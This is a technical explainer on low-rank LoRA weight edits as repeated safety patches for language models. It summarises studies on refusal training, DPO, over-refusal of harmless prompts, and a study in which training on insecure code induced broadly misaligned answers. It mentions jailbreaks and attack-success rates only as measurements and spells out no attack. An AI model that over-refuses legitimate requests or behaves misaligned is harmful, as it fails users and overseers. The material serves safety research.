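# Low-rank weight edits for repeated safety updates to language models

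## What a low-rank edit changes in a language model

A low-rank edit is a small, structured change to a language model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. It changes what the model does without retraining it from the start. Safety teams mainly use such edits to fix problems between releases. Suppose a red team, testers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, finds that a deployed assistant gives usable poisoning instructions whenever the request looks like a pharmacology exam, and the next full training run is five months away. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap as normal, since vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, and proposes issuing patches, as the software industry does. A patch to the weights stays with the model when it is copied, adds little or no computation when the model runs,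 and can fit in a few hundred kilobytes. Whether an operator can safely keep issuing such patches is a harder question, and the answer depends on what an edit does inside the model.

### Weight matrices, rank and size

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of several thousand numbers. Each layer multiplies these vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. For instance, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 1), doubling the first number and leaving the second unchanged. An edit adds another matrix of the same shape, $\Delta W$, to $W$, so the new output is the old output $Wx$ plus $\Delta W x$.

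The simplest $\Delta W$ is a column multiplied by a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 1) gives (4, 8), which is four times the column (1, 2). The input (1, −3) gives (0, 0), so the edit has no effect for that input. For any input, this matrix can only add a multiple of (1, 2), and the row (3, 1) determines which multiple. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to the matrix. This matrix has rank 1, and a low-rank edit is one that needs only a few products.

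A matrix can be written as a sum of products in many ways. A particularly useful one is the singular value decomposition (SVD), $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the input directions $v_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$, listed in descending order, give how strongly the matrix maps each $v_i$ to its $u_i$. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1) has singular values 3 and 0.1. Its rank is 2, but dropping the weaker term leaves a rank-1 matrix that is wrong by only 0.1 in one entry. The stable rank measures how close a matrix is to rank 1. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, which is about 1.001 for this matrix.

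An edit's size is separate from its rank and is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The rank-1 edit above has a norm of √(9 + 1 + 36 + 4), or about 7.07. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2 and a norm of about 1.41, so the rank-1 edit is five times as large despite its lower rank.

### The LoRA formula

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the standard way to train such an edit. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft to make adapting very large models affordable. It stores the edit as two thin matrices:

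$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. The rows of $A$ determine which input directions trigger the edit, and the columns of $B$ determine which output directions it can add. Training changes $A$ and $B$ while $W$ stays fixed. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the edit is zero when training begins and the model initially behaves as it did before.

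The number $r$ caps the rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the constant $\alpha$ as the user's control on the magnitude of the update. The matrix $BA$ is a sum of $r$ column-times-row products. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out that each product has the same expected change at the first training step, so dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. The first step then has the same expected size at rank 1 as at rank 256, and the best learning rate hardly depends on rank. Because $A$ and $B$ grow during training, $\alpha$ and $r$ don't determine the size of the finished edit, so records of edits should also include the norm of the final product.

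A low-rank edit needs far fewer parameters than the matrix it changes. A feed-forward matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is 4,096 by 14,336 and has 58.7 million parameters. A rank-1 edit to it needs 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432, about 0.03% of that, and a rank-8 edit needs 147,456. The count is proportional to the rank, so at around rank 3,186 the two-matrix form needs as many parameters as the full matrix. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million parameters for a rank-1 edit to every weight matrix in the model.

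### Few directions, possibly large effects

Low rank limits how many directions an edit changes, but not how large the changes are or how much those directions affect the model's behavior.

Hu and colleagues found that an attention matrix in the 48th layer of GPT-3 had a Frobenius norm of 61.95. The rank-4 edit they trained for it had a norm of 6.91, nearly twice the rank-64 edit's 3.57. Along the rank-4 edit's four directions, out of a possible 12,288, the original matrix had a norm of 0.32, so the edit was more than twenty times as strong there as the weights it modified.

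A low-rank edit can also train very few values. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept the leading singular directions of each matrix fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only the 13 numbers (26 bytes) that recombine them. They report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, their results table lists the same model's starting score as 88.2%, which would make the gain less than four points. The average over six mathematics benchmarks still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. The model probably had most of the ability already. The same may be true of refusal, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that a rank-1 edit was enough to teach it to reasoning models.

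A low-rank edit can harm a model's reasoning less than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on examples of refusal, the weight change had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers and reasoning accuracy fell, while LoRA largely preserved it. But the advantage disappeared when they repeated the comparison on a model tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason.

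Restricting an edit to fewer directions does not guarantee fewer side effects. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers containing undisclosed security holes, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A judge model rated 3.4% of the answers as misaligned after low-rank LoRA training, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. However, when the training data was openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning also produced broad misbehaviour. The study covers a single model family, and some results come from single runs.

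Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary of that work, LoRA leaves "intruder dimensions", which are prominent singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones.

### Merged and separate edits

An operator can deploy an edit in two ways. The first is to merge it, by computing $W'$ once and storing it in place of $W$. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. The second is to keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file, called an adapter. The server loads the adapter alongside the unchanged weights and applies it on every forward pass.

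Keeping the edit separate from the model's weights slows the model down. Arif and colleagues measured a 24% overhead for a rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B and 22.5% at rank 1. This small difference suggests that most of the overhead comes from running extra operations rather than the amount of arithmetic in them. But separate adapters let an operator store and serve many versions of one model. By Hu and colleagues' count, a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up 354 GB as one model plus a hundred adapters, against 35 TB as a hundred full copies. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a single server can also hold many adapters in memory and use them for different customers at once.

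The merged and separate forms of an edit are mathematically equal, but floating-point rounding can make their results differ slightly. Morris and colleagues trained with the adapter separate but generated text from merged weights, because vLLM, their text-generation software, accepted no adapter below rank 4. They then had to correct for the numerical mismatch. The mismatch was negligible, but it is a good reason to test an edit in the form that will be deployed.

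Merged and unmerged edits are also removed differently. An unmerged adapter can be removed by unloading its file, but removing a merged edit means subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ from the weights, which requires having kept both matrices. Later edits complicate the subtraction because they are trained on weights that include the earlier edit. In the repair experiments of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, the researchers merged a harmful adapter into the base model, then attached a new adapter and trained it on good data. Subtracting only the harmful edit would leave the repair adapter correcting a fault that is no longer there.

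Public repositories also distribute thousands of adapters, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports that third-party adapters routinely lack refusal behaviour. A safety patch (a low-rank edit released as one safety update) may pass every test on the model alone and still fail once a customer loads such an adapter alongside the patch.

### When something else is the better choice

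The easiest response to the red team's finding is to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. This is a reasonable stopgap for the first day because the line takes minutes to write, can be removed in seconds, and can reduce unsafe answers. Arif and colleagues tested a short safety instruction on three models that still complied with harmful requests after ordinary instruction tuning, using 320 requests from the HarmBench test set. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer, fell from 68% to 28.1% on Llama-3-8B but only from 70% to 57.4% on Mistral-7B.

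Arif and colleagues' own proposal is a learned prefix. In place of written words, it puts 50 trained vectors in front of the user's input and leaves the weights alone. Training has two stages: the prefix first learns to reproduce a safer model's answers, then learns to prefer those answers to the original model's unsafe ones. For Llama-2-7B the prefix adds 0.003% to the parameter count and fits in a 4.71 MB file, against 13 GB for the model. On the three HarmBench models it brought attack success to zero, though a model that refused every request would get the same score. Arif and colleagues also compared it with LoRA at reducing toxic text on Llama-2-7B, using the same data and training recipe:

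| Method | Trained parameters | Training time | Added running cost | Toxicity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.0 million (0.59%) | 2.32 hours | 24% | 0.21 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million (0.04%) | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 |
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million (0.003%) | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 |

The comparison of running overhead somewhat favors the prefix, because merging LoRA into the model's weights would remove its overhead. A prefix takes up room in the model's input on every request while it is in use. It makes most sense when the operator cannot change the weights or has to send fixes over slow connections. If the operator can change the weights and wants the lowest toxicity, LoRA is the better choice, because it did better than the prefix at every amount of training data tested.

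An output filter places a classifier, usually a second model, between the answer and the user. It uses extra memory and delays each request, and it can block a bad answer but can't supply a good one. Its advantage is against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left jailbreaks out of their tests because, they said, these typically need defences beyond safety training, such as external classifiers. A filter doesn't help once people download the weights and run the model on their own machines. An operator who hosts the model can use both a filter and an edit, and probably should for a dangerous failure.

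Full fine-tuning needs more hardware than LoRA, mostly because it uses more memory. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the model. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight H100 GPUs to fine-tune their 32-billion-parameter model in full and one smaller GPU for LoRA. The difference in computation is smaller. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, puts LoRA at about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. The extra resources are worth using when the model has a lot to learn. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind on those too large for the adapter's capacity. A newly found class of harmful request fits easily within that capacity, but a rewritten safety policy covering everything the model does might not.

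### Two routes to an edit, and three questions about it

One way to produce a low-rank edit is to train it on examples of the desired behaviour. The training runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took 20 to 75 minutes each on a single GPU. *TRACE* (2026) reports that a LoRA patch can restore safety even after a user has fine-tuned every weight.

The other way is to calculate the edit directly from the vectors inside the model, often by treating a layer's input as a key and the output it ought to give as a value. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a compact example. In one version of their method, they average a model's internal vectors over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones and scale the result to length 1. Calling that direction $v$, the edit is

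$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

This edit has rank 1, with $v$ as the column and $v^\top W$ as the row. It multiplies the part of the layer's output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda$ and leaves the part orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the part along $v$ grows by a fifth. For models of one to two billion parameters, computing the edit takes a minute or two on one GPU, and the result loads like any other LoRA adapter. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) also edits weights directly, but confines a low-rank change to a small group of "safety neurons". The change is meant to make harmful prompts in less-resourced languages produce the same internal response as they would in English.

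No matter how an edit was made, anyone judging it needs to know whether it worked, what else it changed, and what happens after many such edits.

Blocking the exact prompt that the red team found is weak evidence that a repair works. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 400 verified jailbreak failures, tests repairs to a model's internal activations with paraphrases, changes of format and other languages. Weight edits can be tested the same way. For example, the pharmacology-exam trick should also fail in French. *PatchBench* also tests harmless prompts that resemble the harmful one, since a patched assistant that refuses to help real pharmacology students has a new fault, over-refusal. The retain set extends beyond these similar prompts to all inputs on which behaviour should stay the same. Han and Takahashi found that side effects on the retain set varied by model family, with safety gains bringing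 more over-refusal and a greater loss of general ability on Qwen models than on Llama models.

Repeated low-rank edits can add up to a high-rank change. For example, a hundred rank-1 edits to one matrix can change it by a matrix of rank 100. Repairs can also undo one another, as Arif and colleagues found with two learned prefixes. The prefix trained to reduce toxicity cut the share of prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. Averaging its parameters with those of a prefix for gender bias raised the share back to 100%. Training the toxicity prefix further on bias raised the share only to 58%, and including the old toxicity examples in that training did not lower it.

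## Training a low-rank edit from examples

The usual way to make a safety edit is to pair harmful requests with the answers the model should have given, then train $B$ and $A$ until the model answers that way. The training is routine, and published recipes differ mainly in the answers they train on and the weight matrices they edit.

### The procedure

Suppose the team from the earlier example wants to close the pharmacology-exam loophole. It first collects prompts that use the trick and writes a safe answer to each. It may not need many. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful requests, answered with eight short refusals in rotation, and 80 harmless instructions with answers from GPT-4o. The harmless instructions are included so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The team should also set aside test prompts that differ from the training prompts in substance as well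 as wording. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, none of the 80 harmful behaviours used for training appears among the 296 used for testing.

Next, the team chooses where to put the edit. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which processes each position separately. In the Llama and Qwen families, attention has four matrices (query, key, value and output) and the feed-forward part has three (gate, up and down). *Before Retrieval Begins* edits all seven at rank 16. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) edits only the query and value matrices, at rank 32. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mostly use rank 1 on the feed-forward matrices.

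Training then runs through the examples in small batches. For each batch, the software computes a loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the target answers, and adjusts the entries of $B$ and $A$ slightly to lower it. With 160 examples and eight per step, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 20 steps, so the three epochs in *Before Retrieval Begins* take only 60 steps. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, which sets the step size, than full fine-tuning. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set the rate ten times higher for LoRA after finding that high rates caused forgetting in full fine-tuning and low rates slowed learning in LoRA.

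The team must also decide when to stop training. More training tends to make refusals more reliable, but it can keep eroding other abilities, so the last version may not be the best. The recipe in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a rank-32 edit to Qwen3-8B, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the edit) after every epoch, for up to 12 epochs. A simple rule is to choose the checkpoint that does best on the retain set among those that meet a safety threshold fixed in advance. The final score must come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, because the best of 12 noisy results looks better than it is. The team should also record the exact version of the base model, because an edit trained on one version of $W$ may behave differently when added to another. *Safety for Whom?* notes that its scripts don't pin a version.

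### Refusal fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Refusal fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and the loss adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the safe answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token in the refusal adds 3.9 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 2%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

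Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs an unsafe answer $y^-$ as well as a safe answer $y^+$ to each prompt. It trains the model to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

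Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the edit and $\beta$ is a constant that the user sets. With LoRA, switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so training needs no second copy of the weights. The margin $m$ starts at 0. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.02 once $m$ reaches 4, so DPO largely stops changing the model once it clearly favours the safe answer. The loss depends only on the margin, so the safe answer can become less likely during training if the unsafe answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

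A red team can easily assemble DPO data because its logs already contain the unsafe answers. But DPO has been weaker than refusal fine-tuning at stopping jailbreaks. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA edits for Qwen2.5-7B on the same harmful prompts with each objective, refusal fine-tuning cut attack success on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 40.05% to 7.80%, while DPO cut it to 29.40%. DPO did less damage to the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, which went from 71.2 to 71.6 after DPO and to 70.2 after refusal fine-tuning. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the amount of training, since Mou and colleagues ran three epochs of refusal training and one of DPO, at least for full fine-tuning.

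### LoRA and full fine-tuning on 4,000 refusals

In their main experiment, Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests in conversation. The safety data was the training split of the SafeEdit dataset, about 4,000 examples covering nine kinds of harm and 15 jailbreak techniques. SafeEdit's safe answers came from GPT-4, with bad ones found by a classifier and corrected by hand. LoRA was run on this data alone. Full fine-tuning was run once on this data alone and once on a mix of it and 12,000 general-purpose examples from the OpenOrca dataset. Mou and colleagues evaluated the results with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels answers safe or unsafe.

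| Model | Refusal fine-tuning | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
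| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 5.83 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversations. LoRA removed almost all the successful jailbreaks on Llama and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Qwen lost about a point on both MMLU and MATH-500. Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU and 0.35 on MT-Bench, though its weak mathematics score rose. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly every jailbreak but greatly lowered the Llama and Mistral scores. Adding the general-purpose data restored most of the lost performance but left the models much less protected against WildJailbreak, although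 they still did well on two other jailbreak benchmarks.

Llama's 9.34 on MMLU is too low to be ordinary forgetting, because guessing among the four options should score about 25%. Mou and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it begins with the right letter, so a model that opens with an apology always fails. They read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Their DPO results also suggest that Llama kept its knowledge. Full fine-tuning with DPO on safety data alone left it with 11.83 on MMLU but unchanged at 45.8 on MATH-500. The mixed data also raised Llama's MMLU score by nine points, and 12,000 general examples are more likely to have taught it to answer in the expected format than to have taught it that much law and history. Its knowledge is probably intact, although refusing exam questions still makes it a bad product.

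LoRA was not tested on the mixed data, so it isn't clear whether harmless examples would have prevented Mistral's losses. For full fine-tuning, the choice of general data mattered a good deal. Of the three datasets that Mou and colleagues tried, OpenOrca preserved general ability best but gave the smallest safety gain, while LIMA preserved it least and gave the largest.

Mou and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. LoRA again gave the best compromise, cutting attack success from 29.55% to 6.10%, but MMLU scores fell by 2.2 points and MATH-500 scores by 3.8, more than on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best rank was also higher, at 16. They attribute LoRA's small side effects to the edit responding to input directions nearly at right angles to those the model mainly uses. This claim matters more when several edits are applied to the same model.

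### Rank, matrices and layers in reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained LoRA edits for three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The models have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The safety data, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on this data for ten epochs and tested every checkpoint on StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 harmful requests, and on mathematics, science and coding problems.

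To compare configurations, they plotted each checkpoint's safety against its reasoning score and kept only the Pareto frontier, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from the same configuration matched or beat on both. On the 14B model, rank 1 had the best frontier on AIME, a mathematics competition, and one close to the best on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Editing only the feed-forward matrices worked about as well as editing the attention matrices too. Among the feed-forward matrices, editing the up-projection alone was often as good as editing all three and was better on coding, while editing the down-projection alone was clearly worse.

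They then restricted the up-projection edit to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Editing layers 17 to 32 did as well as editing all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and only slightly worse on coding. Editing layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 did noticeably worse. This fits earlier findings that refusal shows up most clearly in a model's middle layers, often along a single direction.

I would read "rank 1 is sufficient" as better supported than "rank 1 is best".

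AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a frontier is made by picking the best of ten noisy checkpoints on the same tests used for the final score. Mou and colleagues found that rank had only slight effects on their instruction-tuned models, and in a different direction. Very small ranks reduced general ability somewhat more, and very large ones weakened the safety gain. Outside safety, *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that raising the rank past a task-dependent threshold makes a model generalise worse.

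Xue and Mirzasoleiman also had to correct one of their coding tests, because the standard software began each of the model's answers with a phrase introducing a Python script. The phrase led fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused, and it made the reasoning models skip their chain of thought. After Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed it, refusals counted as failures. So here too, some of the measured loss of reasoning from full fine-tuning is a loss of willingness to answer.

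### What surplus rank can cost

To explain why a low rank might protect reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler model, a single matrix that learns a base task, representing reasoning, and then a fine-tuning task, representing safety. The matrix starts at $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which solves the base task perfectly, and trains to convergence on the fine-tuning task, whose perfect solution is $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$. Each input consists of a signal, which determines the right output, and a little noise in the remaining directions. $C$ is the average squared size of the right outputs, so a matrix that always outputs zero has a loss of $C$.

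Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but ends with a base-task loss of at least $C$, so it does no better on the base task than outputting zero. This happens because some of the noise falls along the directions that the base task uses. The old weights turn that noise into errors on the new task, so training removes those weights. Training also pushes LoRA to remove them, but LoRA can change only $r$ directions. It uses $r_{\text{ft}}$ of these, the rank of $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$, to learn the new task. It uses any surplus, $\Delta = r - r_{\text{ft}}$, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the overshoot, to erase the strongest directions of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$.

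The bound follows from counting what the surplus can erase. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, then erasing $\Delta$ directions removes at most $\Delta\sigma_1^2$ from the sum of squared singular values, which is $\|\Theta_{\text{base}}\|_F^2$. The share lost is therefore at most $\Delta$ divided by the stable rank, here called the intrinsic dimension:

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{d_{\text{base}}} + o(1), \qquad d_{\text{base}} = \frac{\|\Theta_{\text{base}}\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

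The $o(1)$ term shrinks to zero as the noise becomes small relative to the signals. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The signals of the two tasks lie in subspaces at right angles to each other.
- Each task has some noise, but far less than the other task's signal.
- The largest singular value of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, divided by the smallest non-zero one of $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$, is less than the fine-tuning task's ratio of signal to noise. This makes learning the new task worth more than erasing the old one.
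- The rank $r$ is at least $r_{\text{ft}}$.

A rank-8 edit for a behaviour that needs only rank 1 has seven surplus ranks. If the base task has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is $7C/118.5$, or about 6% of $C$. If the dimension is 15.5, the bound is 45% of $C$. Both dimensions come from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simulations, and nobody has measured the corresponding number for reasoning in a language model. A second result limits how low the rank can go, because the loss on the new task is at least $C(1 - r/d_{\text{ft}})$. A rank-1 edit for a task of dimension 4 therefore leaves at least three quarters of the error.

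The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of right angles, which rules out any direct conflict between safety and reasoning. Real training also stops after a few epochs, probably long before the erasure caused by surplus ranks reaches its maximum. The theorem is a reason to start with a low rank, but its percentages aren't forecasts of benchmark losses.

### Why LoRA failed on a small instruction-tuned model

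Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the theory on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They expected following instructions to be a simpler ability than reasoning, with a lower intrinsic dimension, and so easier to damage. LoRA indeed failed to give a good trade-off between safety and general ability. But the models on which Mou and colleagues found LoRA effective were instruction-tuned as well. The two experiments differ in several ways:

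| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion | 7 to 14 billion |
| Usual safety data | Harmful requests with short refusals | Jailbreak prompts with answers from GPT-4 |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Safety tests | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak, SG-Bench, SALAD-Bench |
| Ability tests | COPA, MultiRC, CB (short tests of language understanding) | MMLU, MATH-500, MT-Bench, HumanEval |

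The theorem may not explain the failure well, because in it only rank beyond what refusal needs harms the base task. If the small-model test used Xue and Mirzasoleiman's default rank of 1, the edit had no surplus rank. It should then have preserved the base task, whatever that task's dimension, if refusal needs one direction, and should have failed to teach refusal if refusal needs more.

Model size is a plausible alternative explanation, but the evidence from Lee and colleagues is mixed. They trained LoRA on DirectRefusal across two model families, and larger models did better in one family and worse in the other. On Qwen3 reasoning models, the average reasoning score changed by −4.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.9 at 1.7 billion, −0.2 at 4 billion and +1.9 at 8 billion. On the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, losses grew with size, from 0.9 points at 1.5 billion to 1.5 at 7 billion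 and 4.7 at 8 billion.

The training data may matter more. After Lee and colleagues trained the 8B DeepSeek model on DirectRefusal, it refused 50% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 0.4%. A model that refuses this often would do badly on almost any test of ability. Yet Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the same model on the same dataset and found its reasoning largely intact. They used a rank-1 edit to the feed-forward matrices, while Lee and colleagues used a rank-32 edit to attention, so the placement and rank of the edit may explain the difference.

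An experiment to separate these explanations would train several sizes of one instruction-tuned family, such as Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, separately on DirectRefusal and SafeEdit with the same LoRA settings. It would compare equally safe checkpoints on both sets of ability tests, counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If size is the cause, the smallest model should lose ability on either dataset. If the data is the cause, DirectRefusal should reduce ability at every size. If the choice of tests is the cause, the same checkpoint should pass one set and fail the other. Testing intrinsic dimension would also require a reasoning model of the same size and a range of ranks, since the theorem implies that losses grow faster with rank in the instruction-tuned model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) already provides part of this setup, with rank-8 safety edits to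 Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B under nearly identical settings.

### Safe answers from the model itself

Lee and colleagues propose replacing stock refusals with answers from the model being edited. They begin each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse the request because it is harmful. They keep the answers that Llama Guard 3 labels safe, remove the instruction from the prompts, and train a LoRA edit on these examples together with the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

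The safety error is the average of four rates: the share of harmful answers on each of three benchmarks and the share of harmless prompts refused. On Qwen3-8B, the method cut this error from 19.57% to 4.50%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 76.08% to 78.42%. DirectRefusal raised the safety error to 23.00% because the extra refusals of harmless prompts outweighed the reduction in harmful answers.

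The argument for the method is that it asks the model to change as little as possible. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution over answers to a prompt, $a$ the share of those answers that pass the safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of the ones that pass. For any other source $q$ of passing answers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, splits into two parts:

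$$D(q\,\|\,p) = -\log a + D(q\,\|\,p^+)$$

The term $-\log a$ is the same for every source, and $D(q\,\|\,p^+)$ is zero only when $q$ is $p^+$, so the model's own passing answers are the closest training target. This holds exactly for harmless prompts. For harmful ones, the added instruction shifts the answers somewhat, but without it the model may produce too few safe answers to train on. When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction and kept only prompts whose five sampled answers were all safe, Qwen3-8B ended with a safety error of 21.3%. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes that filter about 3% of the time, so the filter mostly kept prompts that the model already answered safely.

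Training a model on another model's answers could reduce its reasoning accuracy, even when the two models were about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on answers from the 1.5B DeepSeek model. Keeping the chain of thought in the refusals usually helped. Without it, the 8B DeepSeek model's safety error rose from 19.1% to 33.7% and its reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. Qwen3-0.6B was an exception on safety because its error fell slightly without the chain of thought.

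The method relies on the model's existing ability to recognise harm when told to look for it. The model can probably do this when a jailbreak disguises a familiar request, like the pharmacology exam. For a kind of harm that the model has never learned to recognise, people would probably have to write the answers.

### Starting from safety-critical singular vectors

Standard LoRA leaves it to training to find the directions. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, instead start from directions in $W$ that seem to matter for safety and little else. They run harmful prompts through the model, record the outputs of each matrix and find the 128 directions that best capture them. They do the same for ordinary prompts. Each output singular vector $u_i$ of $W$ then gets a score:

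$$\text{score}_i = u_i^\top \Pi_s u_i - u_i^\top \Pi_u u_i$$

Here $\Pi_s$ projects onto the safety directions and $\Pi_u$ onto the ordinary ones, so each term is the share of $u_i$'s squared length that lies in the corresponding subspace. A vector with shares of 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.1, lower than the 0.45 for a vector with shares of 0.5 and 0.05, because editing the first would also disturb ordinary behaviour. The edit starts as $U_k\,\text{diag}(s)\,V_k^\top$, built from the $k$ highest-scoring vectors and their input counterparts. The strengths $s$ start at zero, as $B$ does in standard LoRA.

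Gu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with existing methods that use LoRA to train models to resist jailbreaks. With CAT, which perturbs the model's input vectors during training, average attack success fell from 19.1% to 10.2% and average utility rose from 56.6 to 76.8. With ReFAT, which suppresses the model's internal refusal signal during training so that the model learns to refuse without that signal, attack success fell from 12.3% to 9.7% and utility rose from 80.5 to 82.2, matching the model's utility before any safety training.

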